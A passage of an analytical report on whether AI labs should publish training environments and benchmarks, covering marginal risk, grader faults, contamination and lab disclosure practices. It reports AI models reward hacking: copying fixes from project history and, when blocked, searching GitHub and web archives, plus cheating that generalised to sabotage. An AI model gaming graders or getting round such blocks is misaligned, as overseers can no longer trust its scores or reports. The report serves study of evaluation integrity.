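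The framework therefore favours restricting virus-planning tasks, especially their graders and answers. The laboratory could publish a general description and its results, and let verified scientists use the tasks through a hosted service. It could safely publish other biology tasks, such as reading a routine blood test, so a task's subject alone is a poor basis for deciding whether to release it. Even protective tasks need review. Grover's developers found that when they used a detector to filter the model's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. A public grader that spots dangerous genetic sequences might likewise help someone train a model to disguise them.

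### Why marginal risk is hard to measure

For a training environment, a first step towards marginal risk is the skill it adds:

added skill = score after training in the environment − best score available without it

How much CTF-Dojo helps depends heavily on the baseline. It scored 9.9 points higher than the untrained 32-billion-parameter model but 1.5 points lower than Cyber-Zero, the best alternative for the same model. Both figures are correct, so someone defending or attacking the release could quote whichever suited them.

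An attacker's best alternative also improves quickly. Zhuo and colleagues' largest model solved seven of the 40 professional puzzles in Cybench. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), published in November, several copies of the open-weight GLM-5.2 worked in parallel with shared notes and solved 39. An attacker today would do better to download GLM-5.2 than to repeat the CTF-Dojo training on the older model. With the newer GLM-5.3, the same set-up solved 157 of the *ExploitGym* tasks, as many as the best closed model had managed in May. The test conditions may have differed, but an estimate of marginal risk from last spring is probably out of date.

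Suppose ten laboratories each publish a similar security environment, and any one of these environments is enough to train a dangerous model. Each laboratory can correctly say that its release adds nothing, because the other nine are public. Yet if none had published, the skill would be much harder to train. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore reject the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. They want researchers to ask themselves what decision they would like the whole field to make.

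That rule is good for laboratories that can coordinate. A laboratory that can't persuade the others to follow it gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents nothing, as OpenAI found when two graduates replicated GPT-2. A reasonable compromise would be to take into account what is already public, since nobody can withdraw it, and ignore what others might publish later.

Even with an agreed baseline, no one can measure the skill an environment teaches without training a model in it. A laboratory can test a finished model for hacking skill before publishing the weights, but to test an environment it has to choose a starting model and a training method, pay for the run, and compare the result with a model trained without the environment. The 2018 report on malicious use recommended that researchers assess risks before publishing, but a proper assessment of an environment requires this experiment,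 which may cost as much as building the tasks.

Running the experiment only on a small model could be badly misleading. If the model fails every attempt at a task, it learns nothing under the usual training method, and the laboratory may conclude that the environment is harmless. A stronger model that occasionally succeeds could learn a great deal from the same environment. CTF-Dojo reports a milder case, in which training added 5.6 points to the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and 9.9 points to the one with 32 billion. A test on only the smallest model would have underestimated the largest model's gain by almost half.

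## Whether publication improves environments or spoils them

Any score for a model's skill depends on the tasks and graders used to produce it. When a laboratory publishes these, outsiders can find mistakes in them. But the tasks and answers can also end up in later models' training data, which researchers call contamination, and then a high score may only mean that a model has memorized the answers.

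### How a faulty grader teaches cheating

Random mistakes by a grader slow learning but don't necessarily prevent it. Suppose a grader passes 90 per cent of correct attempts and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Correct attempts still earn more on average, so training favours them. A loophole does more damage because it works every time. A model that uses it gets a reward of 1 on every attempt, while a model that does the task correctly gets 0.9 on average, so training favours using the loophole.

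It is less clear how much this harms a model in practice. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half the graders too lenient cut a model's true ability by 7 points. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) mentions another in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.2 points.

Training reinforces cheating most strongly on hard tasks. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task it cannot yet solve. Seven are honest and fail, and one copies the answer and passes. Under the GRPO formula, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65. In the earlier example, where two of eight attempts succeeded honestly, each success got only +1.73. The honest failures get −0.38 each, so training also makes the model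 less likely to try honestly.

SWE-bench and several task sets modelled on it had a loophole of this kind. Their containers often included versions of the code saved after the task's starting point, so a model could copy the fix from the project's history.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model in training at the AI company Poolside gained 20 per cent over one weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Its new score of about 64 per cent would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models, but it had not improved on other tests. The model was reading the fixes in the project history. After Poolside removed the later commits, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages.

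In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the problem at the company behind the coding tool Cursor. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks and judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts the model had looked up the fix, mostly on the web. When Jain sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87 to 73 per cent. Cursor's own model fell from 75 to 54 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

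Opus 4.8 copied the fix on about 55 per cent of all tasks but lost only 14 points when it couldn't copy, so it could probably have solved most of those tasks without copying. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a similar pattern in another run, where a model copied the human fix word for word on 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them after they blocked GitHub. A developer who looked only at scores would underestimate how often models copy.

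Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One researcher gave the use of later commits as an example of such hacking and called resistance to it "the minimum". A founder said that achieving this resistance takes many rounds of checking. Barber and Denain thought models were cheating less than a year earlier, but Jain's results suggest that some newer models cheat more.

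A model that learns to cheat in one environment may also misbehave in others. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat in coding environments went on to behave badly elsewhere, including by sabotage.

### What audits of public tasks found

AI models have made audits cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) puts the cost of checking 50 complex tasks with five models at under $15. The largest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for unclear instructions, broken environments and bad graders in 168 benchmarks. Other papers tested the graders directly. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested whether three leading models could pass each grader without doing the task, and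 *Veritas* (2026) ran right and wrong answers through the official graders. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also repaired the faults they found in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model solves by typing commands.

| Audit | Tasks checked | Share with faults | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 34,285 from 168 benchmarks | 26% | The AI auditor reported a major problem |
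| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* | 1,860 terminal tasks | 22% | A model passed by cheating |
| *Veritas* | 82 from Agents' Last Exam | 33% | The grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one |
| *Veritas* | 106 from DeepSWE | 34% | The grader gave full marks to a fix with a piece missing |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 31% | The task needed repair |

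These percentages measure different things, and AI auditors make mistakes. When Wang and colleagues compared their findings on Terminal-Bench with repairs that its maintainers had proposed independently, 58 per cent matched closely. Some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

Stronger models also find more faults in a task's tests. Rajan asked Claude models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22 per cent of the tasks and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 58 per cent. Both had seen part of the real fix; without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32 per cent. A grader may therefore become too weak as models improve.

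Public training environments had similar problems. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories while training a model in 147 environments. SWE-Gym exposed the human fix in the project's history, SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests, and the MiMo coding environment contained reference solutions. Some R2E-Gym tasks had no instructions. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports that 6.9 per cent of 14,601 tasks in another public set, TMax, were invalid, mostly because they failed a check of their own starting state.

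Public reports lead to repairs, though not always quickly. Terminal-Bench 2.0's developers reviewed its tasks by hand, checked them with AI and tried to cheat on them before release. Within months of release, its public trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Half of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired had already come up in outside audits or public discussions. The repairs moved some agents by up to three places on the leaderboard but left the overall order much the same. In 2025 somebody publicly reported the leak of later commits in SWE-Bench Pro, but Poolside still found it there in 2026.

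Closing a loophole is also harder than finding it. When Rajan had Claude write extra tests to block the wrong fixes, 62 per cent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix as well.

No comparable count exists for private environments. Their builders may check them more carefully, since buyers pay for quality, but fewer people look at them.

### What outsiders cannot see when graders are secret

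Rajan could also examine what a set of tests had rewarded, because the SWE-smith project had published the 5,016 recorded attempts that it used as examples of good work to train a coding model. The project had kept only attempts that passed their tasks' tests. Rajan ran 873 of the resulting fixes alongside the correct ones. About 19 per cent behaved differently on a case that the bug report described, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be plainly wrong. One fix removed a login service's check that requests use an encrypted connection. Another detected the random numbers in the test and returned answers from a table.

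That check cost about $46 in AI fees. Outsiders can't run the same check for a closed laboratory's models at any price. Users may notice that a model writes insecure code, but they can't tell whether a grader rewarded this or the model learned it from ordinary text.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating a result. Buchanan and colleagues found a 20-point difference between two programs that ran the same model, GPT-5.4, on Terminal-Bench, and it disappeared when they allowed more time. Someone who knew only the score and the name of the test could not explain that difference. AI graders add more uncertainty. *Veritas* reports that on MCP-Atlas, which uses one, the verdict on 72 of 500 tasks changed when the grader graded exactly the same answer again.

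A grader can be public and still be hidden from the model during an attempt. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes this as common in coding environments. The model is given the task but not the tests, so it can't write code that merely satisfies them. The software in *Train What You Deploy* copies the test into the container only after the model has finished, then deletes it. Hiding the tests works only if the model can't find them elsewhere. Jain describes an agent that found a web page with both the hidden tests and the human fix.

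### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct flaws in SWE-bench, a public benchmark created by others. Some of the original tests rejected valid fixes, and some bug reports left out details that the tests required. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of announcements of new models.

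In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many tests were still unfair. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the bug report. In others, the tests required fixes for several bugs when the instructions described only one.

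The other reason was contamination. The tasks come from twelve popular Python projects, whose bug reports, discussions and fixes were all online before anyone turned them into a test. Developers train their models on much of the same material. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the instructions didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project the task came from, had added this setting around version 4.1.

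OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than one task's identification number, reproduced details of the bug report and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. All three models had evidently been trained on at least some of the tasks or solutions.

Contamination helps a model most on unfair tasks, because a model that has memorised the fix can reproduce the names the tests require. The 59.4 per cent comes to 82 tasks, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6 per cent on the full set. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95 per cent. That model failed about 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Some of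 these passes may have come from good guesses, but memorisation probably helped.

Even fair tests leave much unchecked. METR (2026) asked maintainers of the software projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and the Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it was switching its public dashboard to that benchmark. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23 to 80 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after models copied solutions from the project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly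 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Dan and colleagues published a repaired version in October. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it, and the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Whenever an engineer rewrote instructions, a colleague who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The best model now solves 99.4 per cent of the tasks, so the test can hardly rank the leading models. Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks and found incorrect fixes that passed on 23.

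SWE-bench Verified remains in wide use, and *Vibe Coding* still called it the de facto leaderboard benchmark in August 2026. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) calculates that neighbouring agents in the benchmark's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests. The benchmark probably still separates weak models from strong ones but can't show which of two leading models is better. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks.

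### Keeping answers out of training data

The easiest protection is a canary string, a unique run of characters that the makers of a test put in every file. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if developers do the search, and it misses copies of a task that omit the string. A canary string would have done little to protect SWE-bench Verified, because the fixes also appear in the projects' own code and release notes, which don't contain one. OpenAI recommends strict filtering, along with passwords on published test files.

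Test-makers can also replace their tasks regularly. LiveCodeBench and LiveBench keep adding new problems, so a model can be scored on problems that appeared after its training data ended. But scores from different batches are harder to compare, and each batch may introduce new mistakes. Buchanan and colleagues add that new tasks don't fix old ones that break, for example when a website they rely on changes.

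A private test set gives stronger protection. Experts write the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval in private, and trained reviewers grade the answers, which is expensive. Cursor prefers its own tests, built from non-public code, partly because agents can then use the internet as they would at work. In both cases, outsiders have to trust that the company's tasks are fair. If OpenAI had kept SWE-bench Verified private, models might have memorized less of it, but Rajan could not have shown how many wrong fixes it accepts.

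One compromise is to publish a sample of the tasks and hide the rest. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks, 858 held-out ones and 276 from the private code of start-up companies. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on hidden ones of similar difficulty has probably seen the public ones. Outsiders can also audit the sample to judge how carefully the tasks were made. About 30 per cent of the public tasks were broken, so many of the hidden ones may be too if Scale AI made them in the same way.

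A hidden test set can keep a benchmark's scores informative even when a model has trained on the public puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. A correction added that it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The scores were still informative because they came from a semi-private set that was not in the training data. Both before and after the correction, readers had to take the company's word for what it had trained on.

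Contamination matters much less for a training environment than for a benchmark. A model that has memorised a training task will pass every attempt, so the developer can see the memorisation in the pass rate and drop the task. Contamination becomes a serious problem when somebody uses the same tasks to measure the model.

### Measurement, danger and commercial secrecy

Developers can justify hiding a test's tasks, answers and grader while the test is in use, because publishing them could spoil the measurement. That reason doesn't justify hiding how they built the test or how many faulty tasks an audit found, or excluding an independent examiner who agrees to keep the answers confidential. Once developers retire the test, they can publish everything, and others can use the old tasks for training.

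Danger is a separate reason for secrecy, and it depends on the skill a model could learn from the tasks. It applies to training environments as much as to tests, and it may last long after a test has stopped being useful. For example, a laboratory would at first have both reasons to keep a test of virus planning secret. After the test was retired, only the danger would remain, because the tasks could still teach a model to plan experiments on viruses.

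Safety, not contamination, was the concern when Zarov and colleagues published their recipe for training groups of AI agents to work together. They recognised that it could make such groups easier to misuse, but judged that it would be safer to let more researchers outside the leading laboratories study them. They reserved the right to change their minds if safety tests turned up something new.

A laboratory that wants to hide its training priorities from rivals can use contamination or danger as a pretext. A company that withholds an office-software environment for either reason should be able to name the test that publication would contaminate or the dangerous skill that the environment would teach. If it can't, it is probably withholding the environment for commercial reasons.

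## What laboratories publish and withhold in 2025 and 2026

Meta, Nvidia and several firms that sell training environments now jointly run a free public interface called OpenEnv. A company can use it without publishing its own environments. Most leading laboratories publish few of the environments they use to train their best models. Nvidia, the phone maker Xiaomi and the non-profit institute Ai2 have released considerably more.

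### OpenEnv

Meta's PyTorch group and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv on 23 October 2025. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes an environment as everything an agent needs for a task, such as tools and login details, and nothing else. The two companies set up a public hub where developers could share environments and published a first specification for comment.

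A common interface saves a lot of repetitive programming. Suppose developers want to use 40 environments with each of five training programs. If every environment has its own conventions, they may have to write 200 connectors. With a shared interface they need 45, one for each environment and one for each program.

An OpenEnv environment runs as a small server inside a container. The training program sends it Gym's `reset` and `step` calls over a network connection and can use a third call, `state`, to check on the current episode. Because the program and the environment only exchange messages, they can run on different machines and use incompatible versions of the same software.

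Any environment on the hub that follows the specification also gets a page where people can attempt the task by hand, have a model try it, or see which tools the environment offers. Developers can use the page to find faults, such as a broken button, before paying for a training run. OpenEnv also supports the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to tools, so an agent could practise on a simulated calendar and later use a real one through the same commands.

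On 8 June 2026 control of OpenEnv passed to a committee. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) lists nine initial members, including Meta's PyTorch group, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Reflection, Prime Intellect, and two companies that sell environments, Mercor and Fleet AI. Hugging Face has since added Microsoft and RadixArk. Two other environment sellers, Surge AI and Turing, are among the project's supporters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not listed as committee members or supporters.

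According to the announcement, developers of open models need the project to connect models, harnesses and training programs from many sources. A harness is the program that carries out a model's commands and returns the results, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The announcement contrasts these developers with leading laboratories, which train each model to work with a particular harness.

OpenEnv also narrowed its scope in June. It will standardise how people publish, run and connect environments, but it "will not dictate how rewards are defined". Developers will write their graders with other libraries. That makes technical sense, since coding and customer-service tasks need very different graders.

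OpenEnv also suits companies that sell environments. Mercor could offer one environment to every customer whose software supports OpenEnv, without publishing the tasks. Because the environment is a server, a seller could also keep the code on its own machines and let customers' models connect remotely. If OpenEnv succeeds, it may therefore help the private market grow as well as the public supply. The committee's plan to measure environment quality automatically could be more useful to small groups, which often cannot check thousands of tasks themselves. The project still warns users to expect bugs and changes.

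### Meta's own models

Meta kept its newest models proprietary even as it opened up its tools. It had built its reputation in AI on Llama, a series of models with public weights. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a proprietary model and, according to Quartz (2026), withheld its architecture and code. Meta offered selected partners a private preview, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model even less accessible than rivals' paid models.

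Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The Next Web (2026) interpreted the change as a commercial decision, because a company trying to catch up gives away its technical improvements by publishing them.

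Meta gives up little by comparison when it releases OpenEnv. Competitors cannot learn from it how Meta trained Muse Spark, and outside programmers help maintain it. Meta has also published some complete environments. In September 2025 it released Agents Research Environments, which includes a set of tasks and a simulated phone on which a model handles email, contacts and a calendar. Meta's public safety software includes LlamaFirewall, which checks what an agent reads and writes for signs of an attack.

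### Nvidia's environment library

Nvidia publishes environments that it used to train its own models. Its NeMo Gym library gained 17 environments with the release of Nemotron 3 Super and more than 70 with Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. Nvidia's *Release Notes* list environments for programming, mathematical proofs, chemistry, web search and finance. In one of the simpler environments, a user mentions events and constraints over several messages, and the model has to produce a calendar that satisfies them all. Anyone can download the tasks.

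The library also includes the mathematics problems from the DAPO project and the coding tasks from SWE-Gym, and it can run environments from OpenEnv, Harbor and Prime Intellect. A university group can therefore combine several public collections without writing much new software.

Nvidia has published code and five example tasks for every environment in *NeMo Gym*, but not all of the training data. In the table of environments, a dash under "Dataset" means either that the data is not yet public or that a script generates it. The environments for searching American company filings and for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, both have a dash. Users can see how each environment works and write more tasks, but they may not be able to repeat Nvidia's training.

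Users also have to watch for contamination. The table marks GPQA Diamond, a popular test of scientific knowledge, as having training data. If a model were trained on the whole library, its GPQA score would partly reflect memorization.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to share these environments, because it sells the chips that companies need to train models in them. In June it also added members to its Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that develop open models. Prime Intellect (2026) announced that it was joining along with Mistral, Cursor, Reflection and others. A company that earns its money by selling access to a model would lose more by equipping this many competitors.

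### OpenAI's partly hidden tests

OpenAI has published only a sample of the tasks in some of its newer tests. For GDPval, introduced in September 2025, professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that 220 of them are public, five for each occupation. According to *GDPval*, the release contains the instructions and reference files.

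Human graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict the human graders' preferences. Outsiders can use it as a hosted service, but OpenAI considers it less reliable than the human graders.

FrontierScience, a later test of physics, chemistry and biology, is also partly public. OpenAI published 160 of more than 700 questions and withheld the rest to check for contamination, according to The Decoder.

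Contamination is a good reason to hide test tasks, especially after the contamination of SWE-bench Verified. But the same tasks can be valuable for training. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could get better at GDPval, and it did. A company that trains on its hidden tasks can no longer use them as a clean test, so contamination is no longer a reason to keep them secret.

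OpenAI sometimes publishes a whole test. In May 2025 it released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, with the criteria doctors wrote for scoring the answers. Another laboratory could use those criteria to grade a model's answers during training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for checking whether a text breaks a safety policy written by the user. It has been much less open about the environments used to train its main products.

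### Anthropic's auditing tools

Anthropic has released several tools for examining finished models. The best known is Petri, published in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. A second model, called the auditor, invents the employer, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model being tested tries to use. A third model reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception.

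Petri came with 111 starting instructions, and Anthropic tried it on 14 models from several companies. In December 2025 Anthropic added Bloom, which generates many scenarios for one kind of behaviour and measures how often a model shows it. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had earlier published software for tracing the internal steps an open-weight model takes to reach an answer.

Petri has most of the parts of a training environment, including a simulated world, tasks and a grader. A developer could train a model on its scores, although the model might learn to behave well only in situations that look like a Petri test. A rival would gain little commercially from doing so, because training on Petri's scenarios does not make a model better at programming or accounting.

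The environments used to teach those skills stay private. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic job postings for building them in-house, and Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories. They don't know the terms, but they think it likely that software companies in such partnerships often help create environments or tasks. OpenAI has comparable arrangements with Shopify and Stripe.

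Outsiders can use Petri to find out whether a Claude model misleads its users, but they can't check whether training with a faulty grader caused the behavior. Anthropic has promised to give independent examiners roughly the access an employee has, including access to training processes, which would help them check this.

### Google DeepMind's papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI (summarised in Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The rules were meant to keep competitors from benefiting, and they made it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep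 contributing to research.

Six months is a long time in this field, about twice the gap that Raschka measured between the best open-weight and closed models. By the time DeepMind publishes a method, its rivals may well have found it or moved on to something else.

Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Competition alone doesn't easily explain this, since a company would normally be happy to publicize a rival's flaws. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to give OpenAI time to fix them.

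The rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to recruit and keep staff. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where researchers work, found that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Globally, DeepMind went from hiring about twelve people for each one who left to hiring about two. Zeki suggests that the stricter rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

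Other causes probably mattered more. Current and former employees told Nolan about better pay elsewhere, low morale and valuable shares in rival companies, and one former engineer complained that researchers suddenly had to build products. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, even though it kept its training environments private. Laboratories could use their public tools to attract recruits in 2016, but a laboratory with a strong model and rising shares now seems able to recruit without them.

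### Access to Genie

DeepMind's Genie is a neural network that turns a text description into a simulated world, generating the view frame by frame as the user moves through it. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports that the third version produced 24 frames a second and kept its worlds largely consistent for several minutes. DeepMind tested it by giving SIMA, an agent for 3D worlds, goals to pursue in the generated worlds. Genie receives no information about the agent's goal, so anyone who wants to train an agent there has to add a grader.

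DeepMind first gave Genie 3 only to a small group of academics and creators. It said that open-ended worlds generated in real time raised new safety problems, and that a limited preview would help it understand the risks. Access then widened in steps.

| Date | Who could use Genie |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | A small group of academics and creators (Genie 3) |
| January 2026 | Adult subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan in the United States (Genie 3) |
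| May 2026 | Subscribers to that plan worldwide (Genie 3) |
| 28 October 2026 | Selected testers (Genie 4) |
| 18 November 2026 | Eligible subscribers (Genie 4) |
| 19 November 2026 | Developers, through a paid programming interface (Genie 4) |

Google took almost six months to extend access to Genie 3 from its first testers to subscribers, and three weeks to do the same for Genie 4. Gangwar (2026) reported the start of Genie 4 testing in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced the opening to subscribers in *Genie 4 is now available*, and Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) followed a day later.

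The faster release fits DeepMind's safety explanation if the company had learned from Genie 3 which problems to expect. It would also make sense if the company wanted customers sooner. Computing costs also played a part. Google limited subscribers to 60 seconds in each Genie 3 world because generating every frame takes a lot of computing power.

Developers can now use Genie 4, but they can't inspect it, alter how its worlds work or keep a copy. If Google retires the model, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat an experiment that used it. Researchers can still inspect, alter and copy DeepMind Lab, which the company released in 2016, and repeat experiments that used it. Google's terms for the Gemini interface have also forbidden customers to use it to develop competing models. If that rule applies to Genie, a robotics company could train a warehouse robot in it, but a laboratory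 could not use it to build a rival to Google's own agents.

### Chinese laboratories and Ai2

Chinese companies are known for publishing model weights, but they differ in whether they release training environments. Xiaomi released about 7,000 training tasks with their graders in October 2026. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025, but not the collection of more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 task prompts described in the model's technical report. The report explains how the company generated the collection, so outsiders could imitate the method if they had enough computing power and a good model to write the tasks.

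Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, is the most open of these organisations. In November 2025 it published the weights of its Olmo 3 models, along with the training data, reinforcement learning tasks, training code and copies of the models from intermediate stages of training. A researcher can take a copy from before reinforcement learning, change one grader, repeat the training and see what difference the change makes. Outsiders cannot do this with OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models. But the largest Olmo 3 model had only 32 billion parameters and was well behind the leading commercial systems, so Ai2 gave up less by publishing it than a leading commercial laboratory would by publishing its own.

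### Comparing the laboratories

| Laboratory | Public | Withheld or limited | Reason given for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | HealthBench; samples of GDPval and FrontierScience; gpt-oss-safeguard | Most GDPval tasks; main training environments | Contamination, for the tests |
| Google DeepMind | MuJoCo; tools for studying its open-weight Gemma models | Some papers for six months; Genie's weights and code | Learning about risks, for the first Genie 3 preview |
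| Anthropic | Model Context Protocol; Petri; Bloom | Main training environments | None specific to environments |
| Meta | OpenEnv; Agents Research Environments; LlamaFirewall | Muse Spark's weights and code | None specific; it hopes to open later versions |
| Nvidia | NeMo Gym, with many Nemotron environments and tasks | Some training data | Some data is "not yet" public |
| Xiaomi | About 7,000 tasks with graders; training software | Any tasks outside that set | None specific |
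| DeepSeek (V3.2) | Weights and a description of the method | The generated environments | None specific |
| Ai2 (Olmo 3) | Weights, data, tasks and training code | Very little | Not applicable |

As expected, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta generally release interfaces, tests and safety tools but withhold most of the tasks and graders they use to train their best models. HealthBench and Meta's simulated phone are exceptions, but each is at most a small part of what such a company needs to train a leading model.

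Nvidia, Xiaomi and Ai2 are more open, and none of them depends mainly on selling access to a model. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, Xiaomi sells phones and cars, and Ai2 is a non-profit. The business model can't be the whole explanation, because Meta earns its money from advertising and still closed Muse Spark. Meta's competitive position may also matter, since a company that hopes to lead has more to lose by sharing its work than one that wants others to adopt it.

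### Safety or commercial advantage

A company that cares about safety would publish an auditing program so that other people can find dangerous behaviour, but a company that cares only about profit might publish one too, because it gives away little of value by doing so. Anthropic's release of Petri is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than its decisions about whether to release its training environments.

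Fear of misuse is probably not the main reason for laboratories' secrecy. If it were, they would restrict tasks about viruses and hacking but freely publish office tasks such as expense reports. Yet office tasks are a growing part of the private market, and none of the reasons that Barber and Denain give for building environments in-house concerns misuse. Buyers also pay extra for exclusivity, which shuts out competitors regardless of how careful they are.

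A laboratory could reply with Bostrom's argument about lead time, since even expense-report tasks help rivals catch up. On this view, everything commercially valuable is also worth withholding for safety. The argument is coherent, but it makes commercial and safety motives almost impossible for outsiders to tell apart. A laboratory that relied on it would have to show that it uses its lead for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of this, though six weeks is short compared with years of private development.

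Safety explains some specific decisions. Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training even though this lowered the model's score on a hacking test, which a company interested only in scores would have avoided. DeepMind also plausibly limited its first preview of Genie 3 as a precaution, since nobody had much experience with such a system. Both companies named a risk and limited a specific product because of it. Laboratories have not given a comparable explanation for the broad secrecy around office and coding environments, so commercial advantage is the more likely reason for most of it.

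Legal risk may also lead companies to keep environments private. Many private environments imitate commercial software such as Slack or Excel. A company that published a close copy would risk a complaint about copyright or trademarks, whereas a copy on its own servers attracts less attention. Similar problems have arisen with Google's Genie. Users made imitations of Nintendo games with it, and Google blocked Disney characters after a legal demand from Disney.

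### Laws and government measures

Recent American measures have concerned models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

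None of these steps required a laboratory to publish, register or withhold a training environment, but they could affect one indirectly. For example, if an environment uses a restricted model as its grader, people who lose access to the model can no longer score attempts in that environment. The administration has refused to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in November, so outsiders can't rule out that officials ask about environments during their tests.

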